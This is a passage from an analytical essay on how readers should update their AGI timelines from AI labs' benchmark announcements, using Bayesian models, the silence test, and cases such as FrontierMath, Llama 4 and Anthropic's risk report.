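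A lab close to AGI might well be secretive, to avoid alerting rivals and regulators or because it could earn more by using its best model than by selling access to it. But it would also have reason to announce record benchmark scores, because they help to raise money and the last stage of development could be the most expensive.

Even if labs announce more when their progress is slow, their announcements are only indirect evidence about AGI, because each lab responds to its own progress. Suppose a lab's progress is slow with probability 0.3 if AGI is near and 0.6 if it is far. The lab announces a record with probability 0.9 if its progress is slow and 0.6 if it is fast. The announcement then has probability 0.69 if AGI is near and 0.78 if it is far, a ratio of 0.88, which lowers a reader's probability that AGI is near from 0.20 to 0.18. If the lab's progress were always fast when AGI is near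 and always slow when it is far, the ratio would be 0.67 and the reader's probability would fall to 0.14.

### What skeptics have said

The AGI skeptic Gary Marcus has come close to making this argument. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had set a record on the mathematics test FrontierMath, and a month later the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the test. Marcus said that OpenAI designed the presentation "to make it look like they were closer to AGI than they actually are" (Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

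Anyone who agrees with Marcus should give the score less weight. But it doesn't follow that AGI is further off than it seemed before the presentation, because OpenAI could have exaggerated a real advance. Marcus also doesn't say that OpenAI would have exaggerated less if it had been closer to AGI. He concluded that people should not take OpenAI seriously unless it explained how it had used its access to the test, which is a reason to ignore the claim.

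In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model systems as complex as human intelligence. They add that contaminated tests and selective reporting make high benchmark scores poor evidence of ability, which is also a reason to ignore announcements. Someone certain that AGI will never arrive couldn't lengthen their timeline, because no likelihood ratio can change a probability of zero.

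Some of their evidence conflicts with the view that labs act as promoters. They cite OpenAI's audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct answers. It also found signs that models had memorized some of the published solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

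Other doubters have argued for giving such announcements less weight. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the staff who used its AI most gave a median estimate that it had doubled their productivity. In a LessWrong thread started by wunan, at least one person suspected that these figures were inflated. The post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* mainly criticizes the test rather than OpenAI's honesty. It argues that many of the problems may follow familiar patterns because each needs a short answer that a computer can grade.

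None of these skeptics said that an announcement had made them expect AGI later. No clear example from 2025 or 2026 has turned up so far, although people may well have reasoned this way in private.

Changes in published forecasts can also look like reversals when they aren't. Suppose a reader who puts the probability of near AGI at 0.20 trusts a lab's announcement and moves to 0.38. A month later she learns that the lab had special access to the test, decides the score means little, and drops to 0.23. Her timeline has lengthened, but she still thinks near AGI is more likely than she did before the announcement.

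### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It also had the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. Epoch's associate director apologized in the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post criticizing the arrangement.

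Meyer reports that Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. OpenAI has said it did not use them to guide o3's development. The economist Paul Romer criticized the affair in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, which quotes Epoch's lead mathematician as saying Epoch had not yet verified o3's score.

OpenAI announced a score of just over 25% for o3, compared with about 2% for earlier models. When Epoch tested the released version in April 2025, it scored only about 10%, as Crouse (2025) explains in *OpenAI's o3*. The difference isn't proof of dishonesty, because OpenAI had tested a prerelease model with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But OpenAI had at least advertised a stronger system than the one it later sold. ARC Prize found a similar gap on its own tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3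 is less AGI than originally measured*.

Even 10% was about five times what earlier models had managed, which is more progress than we would expect if OpenAI was using publicity to cover for slow progress. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all of the test's hardest problems. A skeptic who had taken the o3 announcement as a sign that AI was further from solving such problems would have updated in the wrong direction. This is only one case, and solving mathematics problems isn't the same as AGI, but it shows that a lab can oversell a result during rapid progress.

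### Llama 4, and a leader that also polished its scores

Meta's Llama 4 fits the story better. In April 2025, Meta advertised the model's high ranking on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had earned the ranking with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. The public version ranked 32nd when the Arena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Most of the models above it had been available for some time.

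In Meta's defense, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models, and that Meta had labeled its entry "experimental". Meta denied inflating its scores, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

Meta made a disappointing model look better than it was. The model was disappointing because other companies had better ones, so a reader who realizes the ranking was misleading learns that Meta is behind its rivals. That is weak evidence about how far the whole field is from AGI. To lengthen his timeline, he would need to think that companies like Meta are more likely to fall behind and resort to tricks when AGI is far off, but they could just as easily fall behind because their rivals are close to AGI.

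OpenAI also adjusted the scores it published when it had one of the strongest models available. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that several figures changed after the post first appeared. Astra's listed hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%.

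OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates, and some of the changes favored Anthropic. Outside researchers quoted by Forlini suspected that labs rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Even if they are right, OpenAI wasn't making up for a weak model, because with ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra still scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 than any other model on public release.

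These disputes attracted attention because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often labs mislead. For a more systematic comparison, Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared its results with the published scores.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
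| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 |

No difference was statistically significant, even for Llama 4. Mistral's score came from another evaluator, with the company's endorsement. The other seven developers' scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, which could be chance or slight exaggeration. Epoch's margin of error was too large to detect small exaggerations, and one test cannot show how labs behave on others. But the comparison makes it hard to believe that labs routinely publish false scores. They have more room to mislead by choosing what to test and publish.

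### Labs also understate their progress

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. It said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version described a speedup of more than a factor of two as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

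A speedup of 1.97 is less than two, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the public version understated the acceleration. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though Brinsa notes that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

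Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Understating its progress at that time would have been odd if the need to impress investors always led labs to exaggerate. But Anthropic may have had other incentives. Under its safety policy, a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI counts as crossing a threshold, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A company can therefore have reason to want a high score in a launch post and a low speedup in a risk report, so its statements may not all err in the same direction.

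Readers who discounted the labs' warnings about fast progress seem to have gone too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's findings led many people to shorten their timelines. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He changed his own view only slightly, because the labs had already been saying that progress was fast. Doubts about employees' estimates of their own productivity were more reasonable. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster on average, but this had only about doubled the pace of model improvement.

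Anthropic's secrecy gives some support to the other half of the skeptic's argument, that labs keep quiet when progress is fast. The reason Anthropic gave for its redactions would become stronger as it got closer to AGI. A lab can also withhold its best models, and Mowshowitz says that the acceleration is much harder to see from Anthropic's released models alone.

However, the redactions covered evidence about research inside the company, whereas a reversal requires a lab near AGI to announce fewer *benchmark records*, and there is little sign of that. Anthropic revealed in its August report that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleased by how much alarming information the company had volunteered.

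### The best of many results

A lab can test a model many times, or test many versions of it, and publish only the highest score. This need not be dishonest. OpenAI, for example, stated in its launch post for Astra that the scores were the maximum at any level of effort. Even a reader who trusts OpenAI completely should allow for this selection when interpreting the scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test models privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the period before it released Llama 4. To see how much this can matter, suppose that 27 equally good models each receive a score with a random error, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. (Several of the paper's authors work for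 Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.)

When a lab reports only its best result, the report is usually weaker evidence that AGI is near, but it still points in that direction. Suppose each test has a 0.3 chance of producing a record if AGI is near and a 0.1 chance if it is far, and the lab announces a record if any of its tests produces one.

| Tests if AGI is near | Tests if AGI is far | Record announced if near | Record announced if far | Likelihood ratio |
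|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| 27 | 27 | 0.9999 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 27 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

When the number of tests is the same in both cases, the ratio approaches 1 without crossing it, as it did for the drug company's trials. The update reverses in the last row because a lab far from AGI runs so many more tests. If a lab near AGI runs five tests, a lab far from it would have to run at least 17 for the update to reverse.

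That assumption might hold if a struggling lab keeps testing until something looks good, but this repeats the argument about publicity and slow progress and requires the same evidence. A lab near AGI might also run more tests, since it would probably have more computing power and more versions to try.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions. Readers could then see how many attempts a company made to get a record score, instead of guessing from their opinion of the company.

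### When a claim is weaker than expected

If a lab publishes its best result and that result is modest, readers learn that the lab had nothing better to show. This can lead them to expect AGI later than they did before, even if they believe every word of the announcement.

Suppose a reader with a belief of 0.20 that AGI is near expects a lab to make a strong claim, a modest claim or no claim this year, with these probabilities:

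| Lab's claim | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if AGI is far | Likelihood ratio | Belief that AGI is near, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Modest | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

A modest claim lowers her belief to 0.13, but making no claim would lower it further, so the lab gains by making one.

Her belief may rise before it falls. If she hears only that the lab has announced something, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.5, and her belief rises to 0.27. When she then reads that the claim is modest, her belief drops to 0.13.

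Hype before a launch makes disappointment more likely, but only for readers who believe it. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman hinted that the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, was near. Less than three weeks later, he wrote that hype was out of control and that OpenAI had not built AGI. Suppose hints like the first one convince a reader that a lab near AGI would make a strong claim with probability 0.8 and a modest one with probability 0.15. A modest claim would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.3 and lower her belief to 0.07. A reader who ignored the hints would lower hers only to 0.13, so in this case the more trusting reader lengthens her timeline more.

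The economist Paul Milgrom gave a general version of the argument in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In his model, a seller can prove how good a product is and can leave facts out, but can't lie. A seller with the best product will prove it, so buyers know that a seller who offers no proof doesn't have the best product. A seller with the second-best product then gains by proving that it is second best, and the same reasoning continues down the scale. Buyers end up assuming the worst about anything the seller leaves out.

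This reasoning assumes that the seller always wants to look as good as possible, but Anthropic's understated speedup shows that labs sometimes don't. Suppose a lab with a strong result sometimes presents it as a modest one, and does so equally often whether AGI is near or far. With the probabilities in the table, a modest claim stops counting against near AGI once the lab does this 40% of the time, because the probability of a modest claim is then 0.54 in either case.

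If labs close to AGI say nothing about their records, an ordinary record announcement becomes a sign that AGI is far off. But if they play down their results instead, a modest announcement becomes a weaker sign that AGI is far off, or even a sign that it is near.

### Faint praise

A modest announcement works like a reference letter that praises a job applicant only for being punctual. Punctuality is good, but an employer will assume that the referee would have mentioned better qualities if the applicant had any. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013) model this in *James Is Polite and Punctual (and Useless)*. In their model, the letter harms the applicant because of what it leaves out, so the effect depends on whether the employer thinks the referee knew enough to say more.

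Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) tested a similar idea in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*. In their game, contestants tried to persuade a judge that a set of sticks was long or short on average by choosing which sticks to reveal. A stick only slightly longer than average is weak evidence for "long". Revealing one made people think "long" was less likely, but only if they expected a contestant to reveal the most persuasive stick first.

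This kind of reaction can also be a reasoning mistake. *When Good Evidence Goes Bad* (Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, 2011) reports that people given one weak reason to expect an outcome sometimes thought it less likely than people given no reason. This happened even when the experiment discouraged them from inferring that stronger reasons were missing. The paper suggests that people focus on the weak reason and forget the other ways the outcome could happen. Someone who reads about a small benchmark gain and concludes that AGI is far off might be making the same mistake.

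### GPT-5, and how to recognize disappointment

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people who had expected a large jump. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that AI might improve very quickly in 2025. When GPT-5 followed earlier trends instead, he moved some probability toward later dates for AGI, as he explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

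Greenblatt didn't need to distrust OpenAI to do this. He relied heavily on METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would take, and those estimates don't depend on OpenAI's claims. His reasoning matches the middle row of the table, with GPT-5 as the modest claim. Of the launches on record, GPT-5's seems to come closest to having lengthened someone's timeline.

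A single forecast can't show whether disappointment or distrust caused a change, because both can lengthen a timeline after a modest announcement. The two become easier to tell apart as the forecaster reacts to more news:

| News | Forecaster who trusts the lab but expected more | Forecaster who thinks its announcements are a sign that AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|
| The lab announces a weaker result than expected | Longer timeline | Longer timeline |
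| The lab announces a stronger result than expected | Shorter timeline | Longer timeline |
| An outside evaluator confirms the strong result | Little change | Shorter timeline |
| An outside evaluator finds a weak result on its own | Longer timeline | Longer timeline |

A strong announcement is the best test of whether a forecaster lengthened his timeline after GPT-5 because the model disappointed him or because he treats the lab's boasts as bad signs. A forecaster who was only disappointed should shorten his timeline when the same lab announces something better than he expected, whereas one who treats boasts as bad signs should lengthen it again, at least until somebody else confirms the result.

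The test works only if we know what the forecaster expected. After a launch, a forecaster can easily misremember having expected more, or having seen through the hype all along. Forecasters can avoid this by writing down a range of likely scores the day before the launch, with the AGI timeline they would infer from each.

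## What consistency demands of someone who updates in reverse

A forecaster who writes down before a launch what he would infer from each outcome can also check whether those inferences fit together. Probability theory requires his present belief to equal the average of his possible later beliefs, each weighted by how likely he thinks it is. For a hypothesis H and evidence E that may or may not appear,

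$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

The right side splits the probability of H into two cases, one where he sees E and one where he doesn't. So if seeing E would lower his belief in H, not seeing it must raise that belief.

### The silence test

The reader who doubts the lab's honesty lowers his belief that AGI is near from 0.20 to 0.17 when the lab announces a record. Before the announcement, he gave it a probability of 0.2 × 0.59 + 0.8 × 0.74, or 0.71. His beliefs after an announcement and after silence, weighted by the probability of each, must average 0.20, so he must raise his belief to about 0.28 if the year passes without an announcement.

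| | Probability of an announcement | Belief that AGI is near, before | After an announcement | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truster | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Doubter of competence | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Doubter of honesty | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Someone who doubts a lab's honesty should update more on silence than on an announcement, because he expects silence less. With the dates used earlier, an announcement moves his median for AGI from 2049 to 2050, but silence should bring it forward to 2045. A skeptic who lengthens his timeline whenever a lab announces a record, but never shortens it when a lab goes quiet, isn't following the model.

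Suppose he doesn't update when a lab stays silent. His belief will then be 0.17 with probability 0.71 and 0.20 otherwise, an average of about 0.18, so he already expects to end up below his current 0.20. The error grows as he watches more labs. If he applies the same numbers to ten labs he considers independent, he should expect about seven announcements and three silences. Updating on all ten would leave him at 0.17, while updating only on the announcements would take him down to 0.05.

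It is easy to forget to update on silence, because silence doesn't arrive on a particular day as an announcement does. If announcements are equally likely at any time of year, someone who updates in reverse should raise his odds that AGI is near by only about 4% for each month without one, and few people revise a forecast because a month passed without news.

Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. A bad life counted as evidence of guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were thought to try to appear virtuous. Anyone following a single trial would have heard only half of this reasoning. An AGI skeptic reasons the same way if he says that labs boast because they are stuck and that a quiet lab must have nothing to boast about.

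He can lengthen his timeline both after a boast and after silence only if some other outcome would shorten it enough to balance those changes. For example, an outside evaluator might find a strong result that the lab hadn't advertised. But he should be able to name the outcome and say how likely he thinks it is.

People can follow the rule and still predict which way their views will move. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone about to open a newspaper who is already 99% sure who won an election. She can be 99% sure that her confidence will rise, because the small chance of a large fall balances the likely small rise. Similarly, the doubter of honesty can be 71% sure that he is about to lengthen his timeline.

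Carlsmith also points out that nobody should give more than a 1/*x* chance to their belief ever growing *x* times larger. A reader who gives a 0.20 probability that AGI is near should therefore think it at most 50% likely that he will ever reach 0.40. His belief that AGI is *not* near starts at 0.80, so he can give up to an 84% chance that it will ever reach 0.95, which would put his belief that AGI is near at 0.05. A skeptic whose timeline has repeatedly lengthened may therefore have done nothing wrong.

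Carlsmith checked his estimates for inconsistencies by imagining future evidence. He once put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. These estimates implied that he would be about 92% confident of safety when such systems existed. He realized that he would be more worried than that, so the 5% was too low. A skeptic could likewise imagine a year in which no leading lab set a benchmark record, and ask whether that would make him expect AGI sooner.

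### Dorst's objection

The averaging rule also limits what the models of distrust can explain. Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that people can often foresee how their own opinions will shift, and that no standard Bayesian model makes this rational, however much people differ in background beliefs or trust. His argument covers the models of Jern and colleagues and of Henderson and Gebharter. Someone who has seen the test result can predict that the two doctors will move apart, but the doctors themselves can't expect this beforehand, because a negative result would have brought them closer together.

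Yet people seem to expect such shifts. Dorst owned unread books by Steven Pinker and Thomas Piketty, and he knew that Pinker's would make him more optimistic about the economic system and Piketty's less. Similarly, someone undecided about AGI might subscribe to three newsletters that mock AI labs and expect to be a skeptic within a year. On the standard view, this reader should either become more skeptical today or allow for the newsletters' slant when they read them.

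Dorst's solution is that evidence can be ambiguous, which means a rational person should be unsure how to respond to it. His main example is a word puzzle. Haley sees a string of letters with gaps, and a fair coin toss determined whether any English word fits. If one does, she has an even chance of finding it in the time allowed.

On the standard Bayesian account, Haley becomes certain if she finds a word, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise lowers her confidence to 1/3. Her average confidence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3, or 1/2, as the rule requires. Dorst adds that letters can look word-like even to someone who can't think of the word, and that Haley can't be sure whether she has picked up on this. In his model, her confidence should be 2/3 when there is a word she has missed and 1/3 when there is none. Her average confidence is now 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.58.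 She can expect to become more confident that there is a word, even though her new belief will always be at least as accurate as the standard one.

Dorst tested this by giving some people puzzles that had a solution only if the coin landed heads, and others puzzles that had one only if it landed tails. Afterwards, the average confidence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. Draws of colored marbles, which varied in strength as evidence but were easy to interpret, divided people less.

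He thinks something similar happens when people look for flaws in arguments. Readers who find leaked questions in a benchmark know how to interpret them, but those who find none may wonder whether they missed some. Over many announcements, readers could predictably come to distrust labs. This would explain growing distrust but not, by itself, a reversal.

The main published reply, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a 2023 LessWrong post, places the ambiguity in Haley's prior beliefs instead. If she has already considered how often letters that look word-like to her form a word, her impression is ordinary evidence and the expected rise disappears. The post accepts that real people's beliefs drift predictably, but treats the drift as a sign of faulty or approximate reasoning. Dorst anticipates this reply and answers that it assumes people can always tell exactly what they have noticed.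 He also reports that the philosopher Bernhard Salow, whose work inspired his own, drew the opposite conclusion and denied that evidence can be ambiguous in this sense, because people could then expect their own opinions to shift.

In Dorst's model, Haley values a ticket that pays $1 on tails at 50 cents now, and expects to value it at 42 cents on average a few seconds later. A commenter on the post asks why she wouldn't sell it now for 49 cents. Dorst proves that nobody can trap her into a guaranteed loss, but the question still seems fair.

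Even Dorst has to relax his standard for long series of updates. If Haley can predict that she will become very confident of something she now thinks 50% likely, she can't expect her final opinion to be more accurate than her current one. He therefore requires only that she expect each update, when she makes it, to make her more accurate on the questions she cares about, and he lets her forget the details of earlier puzzles.

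Neither side of this dispute helps a skeptic who fails the silence test. If he has written down how likely an announcement is in each case, he knows how to respond to both an announcement and silence, so he can't blame ambiguity for responding to only one.

### If the lab knows how readers react

The calculations so far assume that the lab's behavior is fixed, but labs can learn how their audience reacts. A promotional lab that wants people to think AGI is near should stop boasting if it finds that boasting has the opposite effect. The table shows what the doubter of honesty should then believe if he knows how promotional labs behave.

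| What promotional labs do | Likelihood ratio of an announcement | Belief after an announcement | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce more often if AGI is far (0.9) than if it is near (0.6) | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Never announce | 1.55 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Always announce | 1.07 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

In the top row, silence impresses him more than an announcement, so promotional labs would stop announcing. That moves everyone to the middle row, where only honest labs announce and he should believe announcements more. Promotional labs would then start announcing again. Only the bottom row is stable, because a promotional lab there does best by continuing what it is already doing. In that row, he no longer updates in reverse.

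Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard theory in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker who knows more than the listener tries to influence the listener's decision, and each correctly anticipates how the other behaves. The more their interests differ, the less information the speaker can convey. Outsiders can often rerun a benchmark test, so a score is not pure cheap talk, but a lab gives up very little by presenting an ordinary result as a record.

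The skeptic can't consistently take a boast as a sign that AGI is far off if the labs know he reacts that way. This holds even if, as he might object, labs near AGI want to be underestimated and struggling labs want to be overestimated. Struggling labs would then keep quiet and labs near AGI would boast to mislead him, so a boast would mean that AGI was near.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a listener who doesn't know whether a speaker is a friend or an enemy who wants to mislead her. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the speaker is a friend, and that the claim is equally likely to be true or false. If an enemy always lied, the speaker would be wrong 80% of the time, and she would do better to believe the opposite. In equilibrium, an enemy lies only 62.5% of the time, so the speaker is right exactly half the time and she learns nothing. In a longer relationship,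 an enemy may tell the truth for years to build trust, then lie when the stakes are high. A lab's good record on small claims is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about a claim on which billions of dollars depend.

A reader can keep updating in reverse only if something stops the lab from adapting to him. For example, the lab may mistakenly think he takes announcements at face value.

Alternatively, the lab may be talking mainly to people other than the doubter. An announcement leaves the truster's belief 0.33 higher than silence would, and the doubter's 0.12 lower. If all readers are one or the other and the lab wants to raise the average belief, it should announce whenever more than about 26% of them are trusters. Investors and customers could easily make up that share, so a lab may keep boasting even if it knows that this lowers some readers' belief.

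The skeptic's reversed update requires labs near AGI to boast less than other labs. A mixed audience explains why a lab would ignore him, but not why labs near AGI would boast less. If they do so because they want to be underestimated, this works only on readers who trust them. So the skeptic has to believe that most of the audience persistently misjudges these labs and that he doesn't, which is possible but needs evidence.

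### Where the distrust came from

A reader can pass the silence test with beliefs about labs that he has no good reason to hold, because Bayes' rule covers how to use a prior belief but not where it should come from. Cook and Lewandowsky acknowledge this limit in their climate study, calling it "an open question" whether it is rational to expect scientists to fabricate a consensus. They also connect that expectation to earlier research linking rejection of climate science with conspiratorial thinking. Someone might expect fabrication because of documented fraud or because she dislikes the conclusion, and the network would treat both cases the same way.

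One useful check is whether the reasons for distrusting a lab would persuade someone with a different view of AGI. If a lab changes a published score without explanation, an optimist and a skeptic can both count that against it. But "this lab says AGI is near, which is absurd" will persuade only people who already think AGI is far off.

A surprising report can properly lower trust in its source, as it does in Bovens and Hartmann's model. But it is risky to use that lowered trust to judge the same report again. For example, the reader who doubts the lab's competence might read an announcement, revise his opinion of the lab, then return to his original probability of 0.20 and reinterpret the announcement in light of his new opinion.

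| Reading of the same announcement | Probability that the lab is honest and competent | Probability that it is promotional | Likelihood ratio | Belief that AGI is near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

By the third reading, he has turned a slightly shorter timeline into a longer one without learning anything new. Only the first row is correct, because that calculation already allows for the possibility that the lab is promotional. The later readings might feel to him like seeing through the hype.

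People can also count a doubt twice by reasoning in a circle. Suppose a skeptic who thinks AGI is far off concludes that labs are dishonest because they say it's near, then cites their dishonesty as a further reason for his view. His only evidence for the dishonesty was that view, so the dishonesty can't add support to it.

Grounds that look independent can still be one-sided. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, considers people who scrutinize unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, and argues that their resulting beliefs can still be justified, since the flaws they find are real. But a reader should allow for how hard he looked. Suppose a determined search turns up some flaw in 95% of promotional labs' launch posts and in 80% of honest labs' posts. Finding a flaw then favors "promotional" by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.19. A skeptic who searches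 reports of labs' successes this closely, but accepts reports of their failures without checking, will collect many such flaws and probably give them too much weight.

### Whether more evidence would settle it

Two readers who disagree about a lab might hope to agree if they both keep watching it. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) reviews the theorems that support this hope. Joseph Doob showed in 1949 that a Bayesian who keeps receiving evidence will converge on the truth if she initially gave every possibility some probability. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related result in 1962 about people who observe the same information.

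Doob's result requires each possibility to produce a different pattern of evidence. The three-type model violates this condition, because an honest but mistaken lab announces a record half the time whether AGI is near or far. If a lab announces records at that rate for long enough, the truster and the person who doubts its honesty will both become sure that it is honest but mistaken. They will then return to their original beliefs of 0.70 and 0.20, and further announcements will not bring them closer.

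Readers who disagree about how evidence is produced can become certain of opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a lab announces a record on 90% of occasions. In the doubter's table, only a promotional lab in a world where AGI is far off does that, so he becomes certain that AGI is far off. A reader whose table swaps the two numbers for promotional labs becomes equally certain that AGI is near. Lasting disagreement doesn't require such firm starting views. Danenberg describes work by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz showing that even very slight uncertainty about how evidence is produced can leave people in wide disagreement after unlimited evidence.

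Danenberg shows that the same information can drive two people apart on several questions at once. In his example, one person assigns a probability of 5/8 to the liberal answer on each of two questions, economic policy and immigration, and another assigns 3/8. They then learn that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative. The first person moves to 3/4 on each question and the second to 1/4.

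Suppose, using the same numbers, that an optimist assigns a probability of 5/8 to AGI being near and 5/8 to the labs being honest, while a skeptic assigns 3/8 to each. If an article convinces them that either the labs are honest and AGI is near, or the labs are dishonest and AGI is far, they will disagree more about both. Danenberg shows that with two questions and two possible answers to each, learning that the answers go together in this way is essentially the only information that can permanently divide people on both.

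The truster and the doubter are more likely to converge through evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions of the labs. Under the dates assumed earlier, AGI arrives by 2035 with probability 0.9 if the near hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. If 2035 passes without AGI, the truster's belief in the near hypothesis should fall from 0.70 to 0.21 and the doubter's from 0.20 to 0.03.
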